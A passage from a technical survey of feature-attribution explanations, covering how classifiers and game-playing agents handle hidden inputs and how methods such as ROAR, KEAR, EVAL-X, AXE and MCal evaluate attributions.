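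A high return does not make a rule a good explanation. The logistic regression for the DQN agent in Lunar Lander earned almost twice as much as the agent but chose the same action in only 73% of states. The tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states and earned less than half as much, since a few wrong actions can ruin a landing. The logistic regression is the better controller but a slightly worse description of this agent than the tree.

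The rules for the two video games are also hard to interpret because their inputs are 16 unnamed numbers from an image network. The printed trees are only three levels deep, smaller than the trees that produced these returns.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out which actions a Ms. Pac-Man decision tree would take and to rate their trust in it. The four questions use feature values in the thousands. These values fit the tree in Qian and Zhao but not the new tree, whose first split is at 0.81, so the study probably tested the older tree.

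### Averaging an informed agent or training one on partial information

SVERL and the methods built on its formulas average a fully informed agent's actions over possible states, which measures how well the shown features determine that agent's actions. Wäldchen and colleagues instead trained their Connect Four agents to act with colours hidden, so the output shows how an agent manages without the hidden colours.

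The choice affects how much missing information appears to worsen outcomes. In the earlier Connect Four example, where column 3 wins at once with probability 0.6 and column 5 with probability 0.4, the averaged policy wins at once $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time. An agent trained for reward wins at once 60% of the time by always playing column 3.

The gap can be larger when some mistakes carry large penalties. In a task where a taxi collects a passenger, the agent loses 1 point per action and another 10 if it attempts a pickup in the wrong place. Beechey and colleagues found that showing $x$ without $y$ made such mistakes more likely, because the passenger was waiting at only one of the five places with that $x$. This gave $y$ a much higher outcome score than $x$. An agent trained without $y$ might learn not to risk these attempts, and $y$ would then matter less.

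Beechey and colleagues suggest that global outcome scores could show which parts of a road system matter most for self-driving cars. A city could use the scores to estimate how much worse today's cars would perform if they could no longer detect its road markings. The scores would probably overstate the loss if manufacturers could retrain the cars to drive without the markings.

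## Training image and text models to accept missing inputs

Developers can hide parts of the input while training a classifier, as Wäldchen and colleagues did with their Connect Four agents. Unlike the reward in that experiment, a classifier's labels always determine the best output for a partial input. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, and the average loss is lowest when the output $g$ satisfies

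$$g_y(x_S)=p(y\mid x_S).$$

If the visible words of a film review are equally common in good and bad reviews, the model's best output is a probability of 1/2 for each. But using words and pixels creates problems that did not arise with the coloured pieces.

### Hiding words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, call their version Counterfactual Training. They fine-tune BERT, a language model that learned general English by filling in hidden words, for a classification task. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens (words or parts of words).

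Removing words can make a training label seem wrong. Without "not", "not a good film" looks positive, but its label is still negative. Hase and colleagues reply that the model should learn to make the best prediction from the visible words, given that others are missing. That prediction is the probability in the formula above.

They tried the method on six tasks and measured accuracy on complete texts:

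| Dataset | What the model judges | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 74.2% | 73.8% |
| FEVER | Whether a document supports a claim | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Evidence Inference | How a medical treatment affected an outcome | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 92.9% | 92.4% |
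| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question is correct | 69.0% | 67.8% |

Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs. Each difference alone is small enough to be due to chance, but accuracy fell on five of the six tasks. The loss in performance is still far smaller than in Connect Four.

When Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from SNLI texts, Counterfactual Training improved the model's robustness to the removals by up to 22.9 points. Ordinary models were most robust when the researchers used BERT's mask token, which marks a hidden word, or blocked the network's attention to the removed tokens. They were less robust when the researchers cut the tokens out or replaced the vectors that represent them with zeros. Counterfactual Training almost eliminated these differences.

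For ordinary models, filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising, because averaging an accurate classifier's predictions over a perfect generator's completions would give the best possible prediction. The generator may have been poor, and the researchers drew only ten completions per text. The comparison was also uneven, because they took a majority vote over ten random removals for the other methods but used a single removal for this one, which needs a lot of computation.

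### Why the random seed can affect an explanation

An ordinary model also produces an output when words are missing, but its training may have had little influence on that output. Hase and colleagues imagine fine-tuning BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explaining each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then compares the model's output for a word with its output for the mask token, which is always the same.

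The fine-tuning data never include the mask token, so the probability a model assigns to it depends largely on the random seed, the training settings and the model's prior (its tendencies before it learned from the data). Suppose two training runs both produce models that give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one model gives the mask token 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. The word's score is the difference between the two probabilities, so it is 0.05 in one run and 0.75 in the other, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

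Hase and colleagues accept that the score correctly describes what this model does when the word is replaced. They object that people expect the score to describe what the model learned from data, and they call such explanations "socially misaligned".

On SNLI, Hase and colleagues searched random selections of at most half the tokens for ones that preserved the model's confidence. With ordinary training, the best selections raised confidence in the original answer by an average of 1.5 points over the full text, whereas with Counterfactual Training, confidence fell by 15.4 points. Fragments that raise a model's confidence above its level on the full text resemble the bird's head that an optimiser drew with a mask. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models only seem easier to explain, because a search can more easily push their confidence to an extreme on unfamiliar text.

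The new training reduces the influence of the seed but may not remove it. It also uses only complete texts and texts with at least half the tokens hidden, although coalitions with some tokens hidden, but fewer than half, carry nearly half the weight in a Shapley value.

### Checking that masked text is familiar

Madsen and colleagues close this gap for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, by drawing the share of hidden text uniformly at random. Pretraining for such models includes mask tokens but usually hides only 12% or 15% of the text, and fine-tuning may erase the models' ability to handle those tokens.

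When every token is hidden, a model can use only the length of the text, so it should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this after ordinary fine-tuning, but reached the expected level when its training data included hidden tokens.

No one knows what accuracy to expect on partly hidden texts, so Madsen and colleagues check the network's internal values instead. They record these values on validation texts with random tokens hidden, then test whether a new partly hidden text produces unusual ones. They repeat the test for each explanation method, hiding the tokens it ranks highest, because these may form patterns that random hiding rarely produces. Texts passed this test consistently only when the model had trained with hidden tokens.

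Passing such a test does not prove that an input is familiar, and the test can also raise false alarms. On a few datasets, it flagged fully hidden texts that the model handled well, probably because very few validation texts had nearly everything hidden.

Madsen and colleagues expect more difficulty with causal language models, which predict each token from the ones before it and are not pretrained with a mask token. They suggest adding a mask token during further training, or telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted.

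### Why black and grey patches mislead image classifiers

A convolutional network's filters need a value at every pixel, so explanation methods usually paint the hidden parts of an image black or grey. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in images given to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. Across many images, its predictions had little to do with the original object once a quarter of the squares were black.

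The network responded to the black squares as if they were part of the scene, so attributions can depend on the fill colour. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the regions it ranked as most important for different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

A vision transformer can process an image with some of its pixels left out. It cuts the image into patches, turns each into a token with a code for its position, and processes the tokens as a set. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the hidden patches. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed, the new prediction was usually still related to the object.

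They also retrained both kinds of network with half the patches removed. This greatly improved ResNet-50 but made little difference to the transformer, which had already handled dropped patches well without this training. So, depending on its architecture, a model can still work well on inputs outside its training distribution.

### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a similar remedy for convolutional networks that needs no retraining. Layer masking sends the image and its mask through the network together. At each convolutional layer, it does the following:

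1. Set the hidden area to zero, then fill a narrow band along its edge with averages of neighbouring visible values. Without the band, filters that detect edges would react to the sudden change to zero.
2. Apply the layer's filters.
3. Mark each output as visible if any of the values it depends on was visible, and pass the new mask to the next layer.

The network's final average over the image includes only the visible positions. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as squares are removed in random order, from none hidden to all hidden.

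| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| ResNet-50 trained with grey patches | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |

For the ordinary network, layer masking more than doubles the average accuracy. Its band of averages is essential, since filling the band with zeros instead lowered a broader average, over several kinds of regions and orders of removal, from 0.56 to 0.45, about the same as for grey patches.

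The second network was trained on images with grey patches, among other alterations. For this network, filling missing regions with plain grey works better than layer masking, as we would expect from hidden-feature training. But we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the network is using the visible parts of the image or the outline of the missing region.

### When the shape of the hole reveals the answer

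Suppose we mask exactly the pixels that show a pair of sunglasses, to test whether a classifier relies on them. The masked region is still shaped like sunglasses, and if we paint it black, it also has a typical colour for sunglasses. The classifier may still predict "sunglasses", and we would wrongly conclude that it relied on the face or the background.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether networks use a mask's outline to recognize the object it hides. They cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, so that it covered just as much of the image but lost the object's outline. If a network's accuracy is much higher with the broken mask than with the intact one, the outline probably helped it little. Part of the difference is due to the broken mask uncovering some of the object, but this is equally true for every masking method. Layer masking had the lowest accuracy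 with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, so it depended least on shape.

The colour of a mask can also have the opposite effect, making the background seem less useful than it is. With black masks, for example, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

Training with grey patches did not fully solve the problem. The average difference between masking methods became small, but for sunglasses and megaliths the network still appeared to use the mask's outline. For pizzas and crates, whose masks cover most of the picture and have uninformative shapes, grey worked best. The network likely still used the outline of sunglasses because it had learned that shape from photographs of sunglasses. Random patches almost never form that shape, so training with them doesn't teach the network to ignore it.

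A network can also learn to classify images from masks that look nothing like the object. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, consider images in which an object is on the left or the right, and the class is the side it is on. If an explanation marks the object and we remove the object, a network trained on the resulting images can still classify every one correctly from the position of the hole.

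They express this in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For class $C$, mask $M$ and masked image $x'$,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would add once the masked image is known, which is zero if the fill colour makes the mask obvious. In the left-or-right example, where the two sides are equally common, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so all the information about the class comes from the mask.

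Rong and colleagues found that this leak can be large. They used eight attribution methods to compute masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. For one method, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

Hiding inputs at random prevents this kind of leak during training, because the mask is then unrelated to the label. This is a reason not to train on masks chosen by an explanation method, although those masks would match the later test inputs more closely. Hase and colleagues considered training on such masks and noted that it could require up to a thousand times as many runs of the model.

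*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) later tried to avoid the leak by changing what the mask does. It adds a trigger to an image, which is a pattern that makes the model choose a particular class. The mask then restores the clean pixels, so a successful mask produces an ordinary image with no visible hole.

### Why hiding random pixels hides so little

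Random hiding works less well for pixels than for Connect Four pieces because neighbouring pixels are so similar. In CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. A linear prediction from one adjacent pixel would therefore account for about 79% of the variation in a hidden one. If we hide half the pixels at random, a pixel away from the border has all eight neighbours hidden in only 1 of 256 cases, so the network can reconstruct most of the picture.

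Training on such images rarely exposes the model to information that is really missing. The attributions also become hard to interpret, because a pixel adds almost nothing once its neighbours are visible, so most of its credit comes from coalitions with very few visible pixels.

Hiding larger patches helps because most of the hidden pixels then touch only other hidden pixels. In a square of 16 by 16 pixels, this is true of 196 of the 256. But patches are often predictable too. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite work in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out at random. If a model is trained with hidden patches, the features to score should also be patches, because scattered missing pixels would be unfamiliar to the model.

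### Correcting the outputs instead of retraining

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that these problems persist. In their example, a transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. They argue that retraining is often unnecessary, and that it is impossible for models available only through a company's interface.

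Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its logits, the raw class scores that it turns into probabilities. If $z$ contains the logits for a partly hidden input, the corrected logits are

$$R(z)=Wz+b.$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected output predicts the class the model gave to the complete input. MCal is in effect a tiny surrogate whose only input is the model's output. With two classes it has six parameters, and gradient-based training can reach the optimal values because the loss is convex. The distortion grows as more of the input is hidden, so they recommend a separate correction for each fraction hidden.

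The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distortion by comparing how often the model predicts each class on partly hidden inputs and on complete ones. Across medical images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the divergence more than retraining did. On the brain scans, however, retraining with each patch hidden half the time worked best, with a divergence of 0.0007.

Retraining was least effective for Llama-3.1-8B, a causal language model. After retraining, its divergence was still 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions, compared with less than 0.03 for the image models on all three image datasets. This fits the difficulty Madsen and colleagues expected, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

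XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using it increased the distortion on two tabular medical datasets. If the training data has no missing values, the trees cannot learn how to handle them.

The divergence is an imperfect measure of success. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour. When the whole scan is hidden, the best guess is always "tumour", but a model that always guesses this has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. A model that ignored the scan and guessed "tumour" 60% of the time would score zero. A low divergence therefore indicates success only if the model is also accurate on the same partial inputs. MCal also cannot recover evidence that is missing from the model's logits, and its matrix may overfit when there are many classes.

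Other recent work still replaces patches. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tests explanations of vision transformers by setting 196 patches to zero one at a time. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces each patch with its average colour, which makes the image look pixelated. In its example of a dog and a cat, the logits for the two classes differed by no more than 0.01 when the whole image was pixelated. This is a useful check on the fill colour, but a mixture of sharp and pixelated patches could still affect the network in ways that the fully pixelated image does not.

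### A procedure for training and checking

A developer who wants a classifier that accepts missing inputs could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose how to mark a missing feature.** For text, use a mask token or block attention to the hidden words. For a vision transformer, drop the patches. A convolutional network can take an extra input grid that marks hidden areas, so that it does not confuse them with black or grey objects.
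2. **Choose the hidden shares.** Draw a share uniformly from 0% to 100% for half of each batch and leave the other half complete. Hide features at random, without regard to the label, and use patches instead of single pixels for images.
3. **Check accuracy at each share.** With nothing hidden, compare the model with one that had ordinary training. With everything hidden, it should match the most common class. In between, a separate model trained at a single share gives a standard of comparison. Repeat the training with several seeds, since outputs that change greatly between runs are poor material for an explanation.
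4. **Test whether the mask alone predicts the label.** Train a second classifier on the masks without the words or pixels. Random masks should give no better accuracy than guessing the most common class. If masks from an explanation method do better, they contain information about the class. For masks that follow an object's outline, also try the broken-mask test, because the original classifier may recognise the outline without ever having trained on such masks.

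## Comparing explanation methods without leaving the training distribution

When two methods give conflicting attributions for the same decision, a developer can't determine which method is better by asking people which explanation looks better. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that an odd explanation may come from a poor method or from odd reasoning in the network. Researchers therefore usually test attributions on the network itself.

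### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first and tracks how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked features first. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, score an attribution map $M$ for an image $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Del}(M)=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\phi\bigl(x\setminus \mathrm{top}_q\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}(M)=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\phi\bigl(x\setminus \mathrm{bottom}_q\bigr).$$

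Here $\phi$ is the probability of the class the network predicted for the full image, and $Q$ is a list of fractions, such as 10% and 20%. The image $x\setminus\mathrm{top}_q$ is $x$ with the top-ranked fraction $q$ of its pixels replaced, for example with black. A good ranking should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The output can fall because the network has lost evidence or because the altered image is unfamiliar, and the test does not separate the two. The model $h$ from the earlier examples returns $x_1$ except at $(1,0)$, where it returns 11. At $(1,1)$, setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the output by 1, while setting $x_2$ to 0 changes it by 10. If we go by the size of the change, the best explanation ranks $x_2$ first, even though the change of 10 comes entirely from $(1,0)$, an input that never occurs in the data.

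A method can also do well on one test and badly on the other. Zhang and McMillan compared eleven standard methods on ImageNet photographs with VGG16, a convolutional network. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.039, and the worst insertion score, 0.098. One likely reason is that it often gives high scores to scattered pixels. Deleting these pixels covers the picture with black specks, which can disrupt a network's prediction wherever they fall. Inserting a few of them on a black background produces a picture that is just as hard to recognise.

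### A tournament in Connect Four

PI-50 is a better subject for such tests because it trained with up to about half the colours hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues used it to compare attribution methods by letting them play against each other. Each side has a masker, which chooses the colours to show, and a player, which chooses the move. Both players are copies of PI-50, so the sides differ only in their maskers. A turn works as follows:

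1. The masker sees the full board and finds the column that PI-50 considers most likely.
2. An attribution method scores the entries in the red and blue grids for that choice.
3. The masker adds up the absolute values of the two scores for each piece, ignoring empty fields.
4. It shows the colours of the top-scoring half of the pieces, rounded up, and hides the others.
5. The player draws a move from PI-50's probabilities for the partial board.

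Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win. For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues also entered a masker that chose at random and one that showed the whole board.

DeepSHAP, GuidedBackprop and the Frank–Wolfe method did best, with about equal results. Plain gradients, LRP and DeepTaylor, another backward-passing method, came next. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did worst. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest this is because adding noise to a board does not usually produce another valid board.

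They then varied the share of hidden colours and had PI-50 play a copy of itself that saw all of them. The results agreed with the tournament, since PI-50's win rate fell more slowly when the stronger methods chose the colours.

The Frank–Wolfe result is the least surprising, because that method searches directly for pieces that preserve the agent's choice. DeepSHAP and GuidedBackprop did as well without such a search, and they were also good at finding winning lines. So methods that rely on off-manifold behaviour can still do well in an on-manifold test. Wäldchen and colleagues do not list sampled Shapley values among the methods compared, probably because each move would have taken hundreds of thousands of network runs.

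In one position, PI-50 was given the full board and blocked an opponent's win by playing in the second column. When LRP or the random masker chose the visible half, PI-50 played in another column and did not block the win.

A high win rate shows that the visible colours are enough for good play, but not which pieces the agent used on the full board. If a move completes two lines at once, showing either line is enough, so a method that finds one of them can win as often as a method that finds both. The ranking of pieces within the visible half also has no effect on the win rate.

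The masker's rule may also have affected the results. It uses absolute values, so it is as likely to show a piece that counts strongly against the move as one that supports it. For plain gradients, the sum also includes the effect of making a red piece slightly blue, a combination that never occurs in training.

A more general limit is that training hid colours at random, but a masker chooses which ones to hide. A board with 20 pieces has 184,756 possible sets of ten visible colours, all equally likely under random hiding. A masker chooses from the same sets, but it may keep choosing kinds of set that rarely come up by chance. If each side has ten pieces, random hiding would show nine or ten pieces of the same colour on only about one board in 900, whereas a masker that always favoured the agent's own pieces would do so on every turn.

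The tournament boards could therefore have appeared in training, but they are not typical of it. The hidden pieces also differ from those hidden during PI-50's training, because a good masker hides mostly harmless ones.

### Removing features and training again

Most classifiers have had no practice with partial inputs. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new one for the test. Their procedure, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

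1. Compute attributions for all the training and test images.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with a constant.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in favour of the attribution method.

The altered images now resemble those the network was trained on, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than choosing which pixels to delete at random.

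Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced this result and traced much of it to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores stay. These pixels count as evidence for another class and can be very informative.

Suppose three classes, A, B and C, are equally common, and a pattern appears in 40% of A images, all B images and no C images. Only 29% of the images with the pattern belong to A, so the pattern is weak evidence against A and may get a negative score in A images. In B images it gets a high positive score, and ROAR removes it. The pattern then appears only in A images, so a new network can learn that any image with the pattern belongs to A. The pattern's information about whether an image belongs to A rises from about 0.01 bits to 0.24.

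Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that this information always increases for features shared between classes in this way, but their proof uses a first-order approximation, and the claim does not hold in every case. For example, if the pattern appears in only 5% of A images, the information falls from about 0.17 bits to 0.03. The distortion does occur, as the example above shows, but its size depends on the data.

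A pixel can even support a class and still get a negative score for it. The softmax turns raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so a class's probability can fall even as its raw score rises, if another class's raw score rises more. If three classes start with equal raw scores, and a pixel adds 1 to A's score and 2 to B's, the probability of A falls from 33% to 24%.

Cai and colleagues' main remedy is a test they call KEAR, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, so higher accuracy counts in a method's favour. The table compares the two tests when 10% of the pixels remain. Each figure is the average accuracy over five training runs.

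| Data | Pixels that remain | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest-scoring (ROAR) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | Highest-scoring (KEAR) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest-scoring (ROAR) | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-scoring (KEAR) | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 | Lowest-scoring (ROAR) | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
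| STL-10 | Highest-scoring (KEAR) | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

In the ROAR rows, every method leaves the model more accurate than random deletion does, so every method looks worse than random. In the KEAR rows, every method looks better than random, and Integrated Gradients is always best.

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of photographs, the pixels that plain gradients and SmoothGrad ranked lowest were slightly more useful than the ones they ranked highest. Integrated Gradients was the only method whose highest-ranked pixels were more useful than its lowest-ranked ones on all three datasets.

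Cai and colleagues treat the success of Integrated Gradients as a sign that their test works, because theory led them to expect it. This reasoning is partly circular, because Integrated Gradients computes its scores relative to a baseline and the test fills the removed pixels with the same baseline, which may give the method an advantage.

A more basic problem is that retraining produces a different network from the one we want to explain. The new network may learn to use pixels that the original did not use, so ROAR and KEAR partly measure how much information the dataset contains. Cai and colleagues therefore also tried a lighter version, KAFT-C, which freezes the original network's hidden layers and trains only its final layer on the altered images. KAFT-C uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining.

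This keeps the test closer to the original network but makes the inputs somewhat unfamiliar again, because the frozen layers have never processed images with most of their pixels missing. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pixels left, accuracy was 31.6% for pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients and 19.1% for random pixels.

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-scoring pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. A larger area is better. Integrated Gradients had an area of 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a transformer. Adding noise to the images along the method's path raised the area to about 30 for both models.

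One of their explanations for the poor result is that contributions can cancel. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$, the method gives both features a score of 0 at $(1,1)$ relative to $(0,0)$, although changing either feature alone would change the output. But if the two features are always equal in the data, the output never changes, so zero is a reasonable score.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

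Suppose an explanation method marks the top-left pixel of an image whenever the classifier predicts "cat" and the top-right pixel whenever it predicts "dog", even though the classifier uses neither pixel. If we keep only the marked pixel in each image and train a new classifier, the new classifier can learn this code and get every answer right. KEAR would then give a useless explanation the highest possible score.

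Real methods are not designed to do this, but they compute their scores for a particular class, so the positions of the chosen pixels can depend on the answer. The previous section described how a classifier can sometimes do nearly as well with masks alone as with full images. Such leaks keep accuracy high, which makes a method look worse under ROAR but better under KEAR and KAFT-C. Some of the advantage over random pixels in the table may therefore come from the positions of the chosen pixels.

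EVAL-X (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) is meant to prevent this. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024), EVAL-X tests attributions on a separate classifier, trained with each pixel randomly hidden half the time. Because the hiding is random, this classifier cannot learn a code, and a lone top-left pixel would give it almost no information.

PI-50 has the same protection, because its training hid colours at random. Training it on the maskers' choices would make the tournament boards more familiar. But it might then learn what a masker's choice reveals about the best move, and a masker could win by signalling that move instead of showing the important pieces.

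EVAL-X also has the problem with fair coins. Its training images almost always keep about half their pixels, so it hasn't been trained on images that keep only 10%. Drawing the share of hidden pixels from a uniform distribution would fix this, but masks could still exploit weaknesses in the classifier, as the masks that drew a second bird's head did.

Park and colleagues argue that another weakness of ROAR and EVAL-X is that they remove each pixel completely or not at all. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. One explanation scores these pixels 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. A network can tell the images apart until both pixels are removed, so both explanations get the same result, even though only the first ranks the larger difference higher.

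Park and colleagues' alternative, GOAR, changes all the pixels gradually by subtracting the attribution map from the image. It then uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images, to move the result back towards the manifold before retraining. Cai and colleagues object that a generator gives the tester less control over what the test removes.

### Testing explanations with real data only

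AXE, the score that Rawal and colleagues propose, needs neither altered inputs nor a retrained model. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output:

1. For a data point, take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Find the $k$ data points that are closest to it on those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Predict the model's output for the point from the model's outputs for these neighbours.
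4. Repeat this for every data point, using the features from its own explanation. AXE is the share of correct predictions.

To avoid choosing a single $n$, we can calculate the score for each possible $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve. We should also exclude each point from its own neighbours, a step the printed algorithm does not mention. Otherwise, with $k=1$ and continuous features, each point would be its own nearest neighbour and every explanation would score 100%.

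Rawal and colleagues compare AXE with two scores computed by altering the input. PGI (prediction gap on important features) is the average change in the model's output when noise is added to the $n$ highest-ranked features, so higher is better. PGU is the same measure for the lowest-ranked features, so lower is better.

The paper's example has data in four clusters centred on $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$, and a model that returns 1 when $x_1>0$ and 0 otherwise. For the point $(2,2)$, the correct explanation names $x_1$ and a wrong one names $x_2$. Points with a similar $x_1$ come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is 1, so AXE is about 1 for the correct explanation. Points with a similar $x_2$ come from the two upper clusters, where half the outputs are 1 and half are 0, so AXE is about 0.5 for the wrong one.

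PGI depends on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise almost never pushes $x_1$ below 0, so PGI is practically zero for both explanations. With a standard deviation of 2, it does 16% of the time and PGI favours $x_1$, but many of the altered points then lie in the gaps between clusters.

Rawal and colleagues also tested the scores on models built to mislead explanation methods. These models relied on a protected feature (race or gender) for realistic inputs, but on harmless features for unrealistic ones. They wrote explanations by hand, each naming a single most important feature, and checked whether the explanation naming the protected feature scored higher than those naming harmless ones. They did this for ten models, using data on German loans, COMPAS defendants and crime in US communities.

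AXE ranked the true explanation higher in all ten cases, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 compared with 0.680 to 0.765 for the harmless features. PGI failed in three cases and PGU in seven. Three of PGI's seven successes were less convincing, because it clearly preferred the protected feature to the other, unrelated features as well only in the four cases with the crime data.

PGI and PGU probably fail because they rely on the same kind of inputs as the explanation methods the models were built to fool. For example, if we judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's outputs on altered copies of an input, LIME's linear weights will do best almost by definition. In a wider comparison on four datasets, PGI and PGU even ranked random attributions particularly highly.

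The ten cases were close to ideal for AXE. The protected feature alone determined the models' predictions on real data, so people with the same value for that feature almost always had the same prediction.

Correlated features are harder for AXE because an unused copy of a feature scores as highly as the feature the model uses. In the earlier example, the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the model $f$ returns $x_1$. If an explanation names $x_2$, the neighbours of $(1,1)$ are other data points at $(1,1)$, where $f$ returns 1. AXE is therefore 1, the same as for an explanation that names $x_1$.

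This is unavoidable, because AXE depends only on the data and the model's outputs on that data. The models $f$, $g$ and $h$ agree on all the data, so any given explanation has the same AXE score for all three. In this respect AXE resembles the conditional rule. AXE is suited to testing whether an explanation names informative features, but not whether the model's formula contains them.

The same property matters for *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026). A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different means. The paper recommends that evaluations favour different explanations for models with different internal mechanisms and ignore behaviour off the manifold. These two requirements conflict for $f$ and $g$. AXE meets the second, and can reveal different mechanisms only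 if they lead to different outputs on real data.

Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to the conflicting explanations of the diabetes prediction from the introduction, with $n=4$ and $k=5$. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. With five neighbours, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a single neighbour. AXE also ignores the signs of the importance scores, so the result does not settle whether body-mass index counted for or against diabetes, for which SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave opposite signs.

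A method that searched for a high AXE score could also encode the answer. Suppose a model ignores ten features, and half its outputs are 1. Neighbours on any one of these features then predict the output correctly about half the time. If the ten predictions are independent, a method that tried all ten features could name one that predicts the output correctly for about 99.9% of the data points. Ordinary attribution methods don't search like this, so AXE is safer for comparing them than as a target for designing new ones.

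### High scores from unusual internal pathways

Zhang and McMillan tested the effect of optimising the insertion score directly. Their optimiser, EQO, searches for the order of pixels that gives the highest score. On ImageNet it reached 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet-50, while the best standard methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. But its maps were fragmented patches. Even starting from an all-black image, it made VGG16 predict the requested class in 94.7% of tests and ResNet-50 in 97.1%.

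To find out whether such maps use the same internal evidence as the original image, Zhang and McMillan switched off parts of the network. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the original image and switch off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability the most.
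2. Stop when the probability has fallen below half its original value, and call the chosen set $\mathcal S$.
3. Repeat the insertion test with $\mathcal S$ switched off throughout, and calculate

$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score without }\mathcal S}{\text{insertion score with all channels}}.$$

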